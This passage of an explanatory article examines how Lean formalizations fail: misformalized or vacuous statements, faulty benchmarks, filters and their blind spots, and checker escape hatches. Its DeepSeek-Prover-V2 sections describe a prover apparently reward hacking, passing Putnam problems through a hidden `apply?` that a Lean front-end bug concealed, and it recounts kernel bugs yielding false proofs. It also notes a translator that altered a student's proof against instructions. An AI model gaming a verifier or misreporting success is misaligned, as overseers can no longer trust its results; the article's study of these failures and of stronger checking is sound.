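In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition because it is well formed, but no prover can prove it.

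Lean's arithmetic can also differ from what a reader expects. Lean accepts all three of these lines:

```lean
example : (2 - 3 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
example : (3 / 2 : ℕ) = 1 := rfl
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, division of natural numbers rounds down, and dividing by zero gives 0. Terence Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes how the rounding affected a project on the prime number theorem. An inequality contained the term n^(3/2), but Lean treated 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, so the term became n¹. AlphaProof resolved the inequality very quickly, and the mistake was found afterwards. Tao thought it was probably his own fault for not reviewing an AI tool's translation carefully enough.

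Other mistakes make a theorem vacuous. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem was about the smallest period of a repeating pattern, and the translation expressed "N is the smallest period" as "no number below N is a period". Those numbers include 0, and any pattern matches itself after a shift of 0. The hypothesis is therefore impossible, as this simplified version shows:

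```lean
theorem nonsense (a : ℕ → ℕ) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ M < N, ¬ ∀ i, a (i + M) = a i) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  (hmin 0 hN (fun i => rfl)).elim
```

A translation can also weaken the conclusion. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K attains its maximum. The first line below is the correct conclusion, and the second swaps "there exists" and "for all":

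```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The correct version requires a single point x where f is at least as large as it is anywhere else in K. In the swapped version, x can depend on y, so choosing x = y proves it for any function. Leaving out the condition that K is nonempty instead makes the theorem false, because an empty set has no point where f could reach a maximum.

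Sometimes the original text is already wrong. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its second prover, includes a formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The formula uses u for y − 2x but swaps x and u. The Lean version also omits the definition of u, so the theorem covers every integer u and would be false even if the formula were correct.

### How often translation fails

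Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 60% of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. About three Lean experts judged each translation. These figures already include some filtering, because the system chose one translation per problem using a majority vote, a syntax check, a comparison of the original problem with a back-translation, and short attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove the statement.

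*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 227 statements from university textbooks. In the main test, a translation counted as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it at least 9 out of 10.

| Translator | Statements | Judges | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's translator (2024) | 50 IMO problems | Lean experts | 60% |
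| AlphaProof's translator (2024) | 50 Putnam problems | Lean experts | 64% |
| Two prover models | Textbook statements | Two models | 4.6–6.2% |
| Three specialized translators | Textbook statements | Two models | 10.1–13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | Textbook statements | Two models | 19.8–27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean feedback | Textbook statements | Two models | 57.7% |
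| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | Textbook statements | GPT-5.2 only | 83% each |

The lowest scores partly reflect a failure to follow instructions, since the provers often wrote proofs or unusable code instead of a bare statement. Malformed statements do little harm to a training loop because Lean rejects them at once. The danger comes from statements that are well formed but wrong. GPT-5.2 with Lean feedback produced 198 well-formed statements, and the judges rejected 67 of them. Three human reviewers checked the rejected statements, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the well-formed statements were misformalized.

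The newest models make far fewer mistakes. The judge rejected 54 well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a second review found real translation errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it partly assessed its own work. The review also didn't cover translations the judge had accepted. One expert checked a sample of 70 accepted translations from another system and found that 3 were wrong. If the same share slipped through here, the newest models would still get about 5% of their well-formed translations wrong.

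Error rates from different studies are hard to compare. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that a leading translator changed the meaning in 19% of its output on graduate-level analysis. But *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found that, for methods that use Lean's feedback, changing the judge can move the measured rate by 25 percentage points or more.

That feedback can itself introduce errors, because a translator that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result may change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that Lean feedback was the main reason their system produced more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the extra ones failed the faithfulness test. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking students' proofs, gives an example in which a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean rejected the faithful translation,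 so the translator fixed the student's mistake, although its instructions were to preserve mistakes. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones.

### How training concentrates the errors

A small share of vacuous statements can become a large share of the training data, because the loop trains only on statements the prover can prove. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 statements are vacuous and the prover proves all 50, but it proves only 10% of the 950 faithful statements, or 95. Then 50 of the 145 proved statements, about 34%, are vacuous, compared with 5% of the original statements.

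In general, if a share v of the statements is vacuous and always proved, and the prover proves a share p of the faithful ones, the vacuous share of the proved statements is

$$\frac{v}{v+(1-v)\,p}$$

With v at 5%, the result depends heavily on how hard the faithful statements are:

| Faithful statements proved | Vacuous share of all proved statements |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |

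The problem is therefore worst for a weak prover or a very hard curriculum.

False statements make up a growing share of the unsolved problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's loop retries only the statements that earlier rounds left unsolved. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 statements are false and each round proves 30% of the remaining true ones. After five rounds, about 134 true statements are left alongside the 200 false ones, so about 60% of the remaining attempts can't succeed.

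### Is a bad translation still useful practice?

Hubert and colleagues argue that every well-formed statement is useful for training AlphaProof, however badly it matches the original. Proving an inequality with the wrong exponent, for example, takes the same tactics and lemmas as proving the intended one. If the statement is false, AlphaProof can try to disprove it. Hubert and colleagues add that AlphaProof often resolved the wrong translations quickly, and that some were interesting problems in their own right.

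This argument works well for a mistranslated statement that still takes some work to prove or disprove. It is weaker for vacuous theorems, which only give practice at finding contradictions. That practice is useful because many good proofs work by contradiction, but the contradiction in a vacuous theorem usually comes from a translator's mistake. A prover that learns to look for such mistakes may waste time searching for them in faithful problems.

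The harm from a misformalized statement depends on the rest of the training loop. AlphaProof's matchmaker soon drops vacuous theorems that are easy to prove, whereas basic expert iteration gives them the most weight.

AlphaProof's results show that a prover can improve a great deal on a curriculum with many bad translations. They don't show that the bad translations helped, because the published scores come from training on the whole collection. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a prover with equal computation, one on filtered statements and one on unfiltered ones, and test both on problems that people had checked.

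Bad statements are much more clearly a problem when they appear in a test. A benchmark score is supposed to measure how many of the intended problems a prover can solve, and proving a vacuous version of a problem doesn't show that it can solve the intended one. The proof that OpenAI published in 2022 as an example of multi-step reasoning had this fault, because it depended on a typo.

### Filters and what they miss

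Developers can check statements before training on them, but each method has blind spots:

| Filter | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the negation | False statements | Vacuous and weakened statements, because they are true |
| Prove False from the hypotheses | Vacuous statements | Weakened conclusions and most false statements |
| Translate back and compare | Visible changes, such as a missing condition | Lean's unusual arithmetic |
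| Ask a model to compare the two versions | Any kind of error, but unreliably | Subtle changes in meaning |
| Prove equivalence to an expert's version | Any difference in logical content | Differences between two statements that are both easy to prove |

The first two tests use the prover itself. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, recommended both to DeepSeek for cleaning up ProverBench and credited them to the company's first prover paper, from 2024. To test for contradictory hypotheses, a program keeps the hypotheses and replaces the conclusion with `False`. If the prover can prove this new statement, the original theorem is vacuous, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because the contradiction may be too hard to find.

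The test for contradictions also needs an exception. One way to state that √2 is irrational is "if a² = 2b² and b is not 0, then False" for whole numbers a and b. Proving this theorem means showing that its hypotheses contradict each other, so a filter that discarded every statement with contradictory hypotheses would remove good problems.

Translating back into ordinary language would probably not have caught Tao's mistake. The Lean text contains `n^(3/2)`, and the obvious translation is "n to the power three halves", which matches the original. The translation back can also introduce a new error, or accidentally repair one in the formal statement.

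Model judges can be fairly accurate on typical translations. Zhang and colleagues compared their two judges with human reviewers on 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54, and the humans confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the judges accepted. LeanScorer, an existing automated method, agreed with the humans on only 45. Using two judges may have helped little, because Gemini also accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems.

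Judges do worse when the task is to find specific errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to check about four warnings to find one real error. GPT-5.2 was best at spotting wrong definitions and worst at spotting mistakes in the original problems.

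People also disagree about faithfulness. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a ProofNet exercise as defective because the Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. The exercise asks for a subspace that a linear map sends onto the map's whole range without sending any nonzero vector in the subspace to zero. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so omitting the condition makes the theorem more general but still true.

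Equivalence proofs avoid these judgments but need an expert's version to compare with. Hubert and colleagues used them to train AlphaProof's translator. For problems that experts had already formalized, a version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove that the machine's statement was equivalent to the expert's. Translations it proved equivalent were added to the translator's training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

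The low computing power used to test equivalence may have been an advantage, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. A strong enough prover could show that "1 + 1 = 2" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem by proving both. An unrestricted equivalence test would then accept the first as a translation of the second.

The BEq method addresses this by requiring the proof in each direction to use the other statement. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 183 pairs of accepted translations. BEq confirmed equivalence for all 46 pairs that were written the same way, but for only 67 of the 137 that were written differently. The rest may still be equivalent, because the search for a proof was limited.

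### Errors in the benchmarks

Benchmarks need more careful checking than training data, since one bad statement affects every prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for common mistakes in Lean statements. One flags subtraction of natural numbers unless Lean can prove that the result isn't cut off at 0. They ran these programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F, ProofNet and ProverBench.

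The programs produced 4,833 warnings, many about harmless code, and proved that 398 were real faults. Half of these, 199, involved axioms in ProverBench's problem files. A prover might cite these axioms instead of finding a proof. The programs also found counterexamples to 55 of the 5,560 statements in FormalMath and to five in ProverBench. These totals count some faults more than once because several versions contain the same problems.

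MiniF2F has an additional problem, which is that so many versions exist, because various groups have made their own corrections. The number of proven faults depends on the version:

| Version of miniF2F | Problems | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 version, early release | 488 | 13 |
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 version, later release | 488 | 6 |
| Kimina-Prover version (test half only) | 244 | 1 |
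| Harmonic's version | 485 | 0 |

A version with a low count may still contain errors, because these programs can't check whether a statement matches the original problem. In May 2025, Rute wrote that Numina's version, which the best provers were using, had many false and vacuous problems. He thought Harmonic's was the cleanest, but Harmonic had divided the problems differently between validation and test. Within hours, another forum member, Justin Asher, posted a version with Harmonic's statements and the original division.

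Rute also pointed out that DeepSeek's paper displays a proof of a misformalized miniF2F problem. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* quotes Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, raising a similar concern.

Errors in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with proven faults that made them impossible, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small version solved three and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved two. On ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects may partly cancel out. Each problem in the test half of miniF2F is worth 0.4 points, so a lead of a point or two means little if the provers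 were tested on different versions of the benchmark.

Even a correct update to a formal statement can change how hard it is to prove. An exercise in ProofNet involves a "perfect set", which mathlib did not define when the benchmark came out, so ProofNet included its own definition. A later version uses mathlib's definition. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean the newer one lets a prover use many existing lemmas, while with the older one the prover would first have to show that the definitions agree.

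### Comparing the statement with the paper

Misformalized statements also cause trouble in research. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124, from a list of open questions by Paul Erdős, that was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found an easy proof, so an unexpectedly quick proof is a good reason to reread the statement. The formal version of another problem mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero.

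Buzzard's first test for any theorem "checked in Lean" is whether the main Lean statement matches the main theorem in the paper. A Lean expert can usually check this quickly when mathlib already has the necessary definitions, as it does for Fermat's Last Theorem. For other theorems, it can be a large job, as with the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, for which a proposed Lean statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

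The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated Lean code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, because if one sporadic group were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A proof is less reassuring when a mistake would make the theorem easier. If a definition were loose enough to cover groups it shouldn't, the theorem could still be true and Lean would still accept the proof.

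Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem, so having Lean code does not mean that the main result is formally proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with some Lean code. On Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the collection before some formalizations were complete.

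### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), OpenAI's system of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model translated it into Lean in another 17. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines.

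Part of the dispute is whether the proof addresses the right problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether smooth solutions always exist, and its official description also accepts a proof that solutions can break down when an outside force is applied. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof appears to qualify for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the version with a force as less interesting and probably much easier. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this disagreement, which is about which question mathematicians wanted answered. In November, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the version without a force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

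People also need to check that OpenAI's Lean theorem matches the version in the prize description. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* says that, as far as its author could find, nobody outside the company had announced such a check by September 20. A mismatch is a real risk, because an earlier Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was already circulating and may have been wrong. In a January 2026 forum thread, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed a claimed solution that used that statement. Skrivan remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated and full of issues, and thought this statement was wrong too.

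One solution is for experts to agree on a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. For open problems, Rute (2025) recommended "challenge files" that contain the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Every prover then works on the same statement, and reviewers only have to check it once. Rute warned that this statement could still be misformalized.

The most detailed criticism concerns the steps of the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written paper with its Lean code and found two places where they differ. The first is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions F that repeat in two directions, and an operation N⁻¹ that reverses a derivative in one fixed direction. The estimate limits the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives:

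$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The subscript and superscript give the number of derivatives used on each side, and C_m and K_m are constants. The paper's result uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean result uses m + 5, which makes the Lean result weaker. The difference comes from an infinite sum in the proof, whose terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean code. Both sums are finite, but the faster decay requires an extra derivative.

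The second difference is in the proof that solutions of the equations are unique. The paper and the Lean code use different methods to prove different bounds on a term involving pressure. The Lean bound includes an additional quantity, so neither bound follows easily from the other.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes this as a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. But Bastounis and colleagues do not challenge the main Lean theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that Lean's acceptance of one proof doesn't establish that a different proof on paper is correct. OpenAI describes its repository as containing "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, which doesn't clearly commit it to following the paper's argument. However, the estimate in Lemma 8.6 is arguably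 one of these results, and the closest Lean theorem is weaker.

They reproduced the effect with a much simpler problem, which was to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was right.

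A translator that revises a proof until Lean accepts it will tend to produce such mismatches, since Lean doesn't check whether the reasoning stayed the same. If the written proof has a mistake, the translator has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language creates another translation to check. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than any fixed level of a standard scale of unsolvable problems. This worst-case result doesn't rule out reliable translation of most ordinary papers. In their study, GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in under four minutes.

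The Lean proof of the main theorem uses the weaker estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on the stronger one. A mathematician who only wants to use the main theorem needs to check its Lean statement and the definitions behind it. Anyone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate from Lemma 8.6 in other work still has to check the written proof by hand.

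## How can an invalid proof be accepted?

A training program can count an invalid proof as a success even when the statement is formalized correctly. This differs from misformalization, where the proof is usually valid but proves the wrong thing. An escape hatch is a convenience feature, such as `sorry`, or a bug that lets an incomplete or invalid proof pass as finished in a proof assistant. Escape hatches are riskier in a training loop than in ordinary use because the model learns to repeat whatever gets accepted.

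### From the model's text to the reward

A prover's output passes through Lean's front end, which turns the text into a proof term, then the kernel, and finally a script that reads the result and assigns the reward. An invalid proof can get through at any of these stages:

| Layer | What can go wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and front end | The file changes what the notation means, or the front end loses an error | Compare the stored theorem with a trusted copy |
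| Placeholders | The proof contains `sorry`, or a tactic inserts one | List the axioms the theorem depends on |
| Added axioms | The file assumes something that implies the theorem | Allow only the three standard axioms |
| Compiled evaluation | Lean trusts the result of a compiled program that has a bug | Reject proofs that depend on compiled code |
| Kernel | The kernel skips a check that it should make | Recheck with independent kernels |
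| Script | The script takes the absence of an error message as success | Require evidence that the theorem was stored and checked |

Lean lets users define their own notation, which is useful to mathematicians, but the same text can then mean different things in different files. In a forum thread about the prover by Ren and colleagues, David Xu posted a file that redefined the name of the square root function so that it left numbers unchanged. Lean then accepted a theorem that appears to state that the square root of 2 is 2. Under the new definition the theorem meant 2 = 2, so the kernel was correct to accept it. SafeVerify, a checking tool, compiles a trusted copy of the statement separately and compares it with the submitted one, so it rejected the file.

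Added axioms are easier to detect, but only if someone looks for them. A participant in the same thread recalled that an axiom asserting the false proposition had turned up during work on an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, and that nobody had thought to check for one.

Many people deliberately use compiled evaluation to keep long calculations out of the kernel, which calculates slowly. The tactic `native_decide` compiles and runs the calculation, then adds an axiom that the result is correct. The proof therefore depends on Lean's compiler and every compiled function involved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a very short "proof" of the theorem. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel. The security company found it while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6,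 and Lean's developers included a patch in the first release candidate of version 4.34.0. Listing a proof's axioms shows whether it relies on compiled evaluation.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

The best-documented case of a prover using an escape hatch involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. In the original paper, Ren and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter model, in its quick mode, had unexpectedly solved 13 Putnam problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. The smaller model often used mathlib functions for the sizes of possibly infinite sets, and the larger one did not. The paper presented this as "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and printed two of the proofs.

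The next day, a Lean user named Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs relied on `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing difficult. This command searches the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal. If it can't prove the goal, it inserts the same kind of placeholder as `sorry`, which should trigger Lean's usual warning.

In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a fault in the front end could suppress that warning along with any later errors. In certain proofs, Lean then neither stored the theorem nor sent the proof to the kernel, and it gave no message. The set-size functions mattered only because they helped trigger this fault.

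The script for DeepSeek's previous prover checked Lean's messages and counted a proof as correct if Lean reported no problem. Huajian Xin, who had worked on that prover, thought the new one used the same method. Lean reported no problem here, so a script of this kind would accept the proof.

Lean users identified three of these proofs: the two in the paper and one among the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released. The miniF2F theorem says that if n non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least n. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the model wrote `apply?` in place of a proof of that inequality. The model's version of the inequality was also false. It contained the exponent 1/m, which Lean rounds down to 0 for every whole number m above 1, so no lemma could have finished the proof.

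### Which checks would have caught it?

Participants in the thread tried the available checks on the hidden proofs, and Rute summarized the results for DeepSeek's team. Several standard checks failed:

| Check | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Building the file in Lean 4.9.0 | No error |
| Reading Lean 4.9.0's messages | No warning about `sorry` |
| lean4checker, which sends stored theorems through the kernel again | No error, because Lean never stored the theorem |
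| Listing the theorem's axioms | Unknown theorem |
| SafeVerify or a similar comparison with a reference file | Theorem missing |
| Running Lean's autograder on version 4.15.0 | Proof contains `sorry` |

Rute calls lean4checker the gold standard in general, but it can only recheck theorems that Lean has stored. Listing the axioms did expose the problem. The list was supposed to include the axiom behind `sorry`, but the command instead produced an error because Lean had no such theorem.

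Axiom listings can fail too. While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Thomas Zhu found a separate fault in Lean 4.19.0, where an incomplete proof could produce an error message while the axiom listing reported no axioms. Building the file catches this fault but misses the one in Lean 4.9.0, which only the axiom listing catches. Zhu therefore suggested doing both, but doubted that this would be enough to catch future faults.

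Comparison with a reference file is a stronger check because it requires evidence of success. SafeVerify looks for a stored theorem whose name and statement match the reference, checks its proof with the kernel, and rejects the proof if it uses any axiom outside the standard three. If the theorem is missing, the check fails. DeepSeek's script, by contrast, apparently accepted a proof unless it found a reported problem.

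A newer version of Lean would also have avoided the problem, which affected versions up to 4.12.0. But upgrading can break existing proofs. When another user ran DeepSeek's released proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because lemmas had changed names. A company with a large collection of proofs for an old version therefore has a practical reason to keep using it despite its bugs.

### What DeepSeek corrected

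The main results held up. A forum user called GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on all the released miniF2F proofs. The only invalid proof was the one already known. Another proof failed at first because the computer didn't have enough memory, but it passed on a larger machine. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the larger model's 49 Putnam proofs, and all of them passed. The total still dropped to 47 because errors in two of the statements, unrelated to the fault in Lean, made them much too easy.

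DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. In the new version, DeepSeek acknowledges that the 7-billion-parameter model used the bug to pass several Putnam problems and describes this behavior as "noticeably absent" from the larger model's outputs. DeepSeek also removed the invalid miniF2F proof from its released files and lowered the count for the validation half by one.

It isn't clear which model wrote the miniF2F proof. The count that changed is in a table of the larger model's results, so GasStationManager inferred that the larger model had written it. But Ren and colleagues collected most of the validation proofs during training, when a small prover was doing much of the proving, so the small prover could also have written it.

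### Did training reinforce the habit?

Training could easily have reinforced the use of a hidden `apply?`, because it looked like a success in both expert iteration and DeepSeek's later reinforcement learning stage.

Some evidence suggests that this happened. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous model, and the smaller new model used it together with functions that have little to do with the problems. Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, but after more tests he concluded that the model had probably discovered and exploited the fault. The original table also counts the invalid miniF2F proof among those collected during training, so at least one such proof was probably in the training data.

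DeepSeek's practice of retrying only unsolved problems would have made this worse, because the prover rarely finds genuine proofs for them. Suppose 1,000 problems remain, and in one round the prover finds genuine proofs for 50 and gets invalid proofs of another 20 accepted by using the fault. Then 20 of the 70 new proofs, or 29%, are invalid, even though the fault was used on only 2% of the problems. In the next round, the remaining problems are harder, and the model has 20 examples of proofs that use the fault.

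But the habit appeared in only one of the 439 released miniF2F proofs, and participants wondered why the model didn't use it everywhere if it worked so well. Perhaps the model had rarely found the right combination, or training ended before the habit could become common.

DeepSeek has not published how many accepted training proofs relied on the fault, or when the first one appeared. The smaller model trained on proofs from expert iteration and on outputs that the larger model produced during reinforcement learning, then went through reinforcement learning itself. It could have learned to write proofs that rely on the fault from any of these. Measuring how much training contributed would require repeating it with a repaired checker and comparing how often the original and retrained models write such proofs.

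GasStationManager argued in Rute's thread that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it finds one, since training treats the resulting proofs as correct. He recommended using the safest possible check during training, even though it is slower, because a lab that discovers the problem later may have to repeat expensive training.

### An audit of 635 published proofs

Other published proofs may have problems similar to those in the DeepSeek case. In *ProofGate* (2026), Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined the released proofs of three provers and found 635 to check, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry` or used any axioms beyond the standard three and those that `native_decide` adds.

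All 438 DeepSeek proofs passed the strict test, which allows only the standard axioms. DeepSeek had already removed the invalid proof, so the test covered only the cleaned-up collection, not what the model wrote during training. Eleven of Kimina-Prover's 197 proofs failed because they used `native_decide`. These proofs aren't necessarily wrong, but they depend on Lean's compiler. Without them, Kimina-Prover's score on the 244 test problems would fall from 80.7% to 76.2%.

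The other prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, couldn't be audited because the files described as released proofs contained the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of every proof. The prover's reported scores may still be right, but outsiders can't confirm them from those files.

The audit is reassuring about two sets of published proofs, but Yang and colleagues could only check what the developers had released. A training loop accepts far more proofs than anyone publishes, and the model learns from those accepted proofs.

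### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The proofs in the DeepSeek case never reached the kernel, but in July 2026 the kernel itself accepted an invalid proof. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

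*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a fault in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because it mentions trees inside another type, lists. To handle such definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, and during this step it dropped certain unused arguments before checking them. An invalid expression in one of those arguments could therefore lead to a proof of any statement, even a false one.

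Lean's front end does check these arguments, so ordinary Lean code can't trigger the fault. The false proof used metaprogramming, which means writing Lean code that constructs definitions and can send them straight to the kernel.

The proof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the arguments that Lean's kernel missed, but this version had an unrelated fault and did not verify a type name in another kind of expression. Because of that fault, it wrongly accepted the expression in the false proof that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developer had fixed the fault about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

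Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both faults were discovered at the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of the false proposition and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the fault also affected users of comparator, the tool recommended for checking untrusted proofs. Comparator protects against tampering with the checking process, but it still relies on a kernel to check the exported proof.

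The false disproof didn't fool people for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two specialists in formal verification, describes it as a playful part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a verified proof checker he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could tell that it was a cheat, but a training loop has no such reviewer unless someone adds one.

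### The search for more faults

Other faults in the kernel had turned up shortly before. Lean 4.32.1 (2026), released on July 22, fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The fault did not affect comparator.

After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes (2026) list 12 kernel changes. Some fix soundness faults, while others only add precautions. Two of the faults, including the one behind the false disproof, could let an invalid proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an independent kernel such as nanoda.

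Version 4.33.1 of Lean (2026) followed on August 21 with fixes for several different kinds of fault:

- The kernel stored the results of equality checks and combined them. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal, even where its own test would have rejected that directly. The outcome could therefore depend on the order of earlier checks. An OpenAI agent produced two false proofs from this fault, and nanoda rejected both.
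- The kernel misjudged whether certain expressions were propositions. Nanoda had the same fault.
- A counter used to manage memory could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe.
- Older versions of the library that Lean uses for very large numbers had bugs that could produce wrong results.

Even an independent kernel can accept a false proof if it has the same fault as the official kernel. Lean4lean, another kernel, had copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types and so had the same fault in the Collatz case. The developers believe Lean4lean didn't have the fault involving propositions that the official kernel shared with nanoda. With current versions, at least one of the three kernels would probably have rejected each of these false proofs.

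### Kernels with a proof of correctness

Adding more kernels makes it less likely that they all accept the same invalid proof. Another option is to prove that a kernel doesn't accept invalid proofs. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026) that Lean 4.35.0 includes con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a formal proof of consistency. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

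The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In this model, Lean's types are interpreted as sets and its proofs as elements of those sets, with all the rules respected. The false proposition corresponds to the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

This guarantee has limits:

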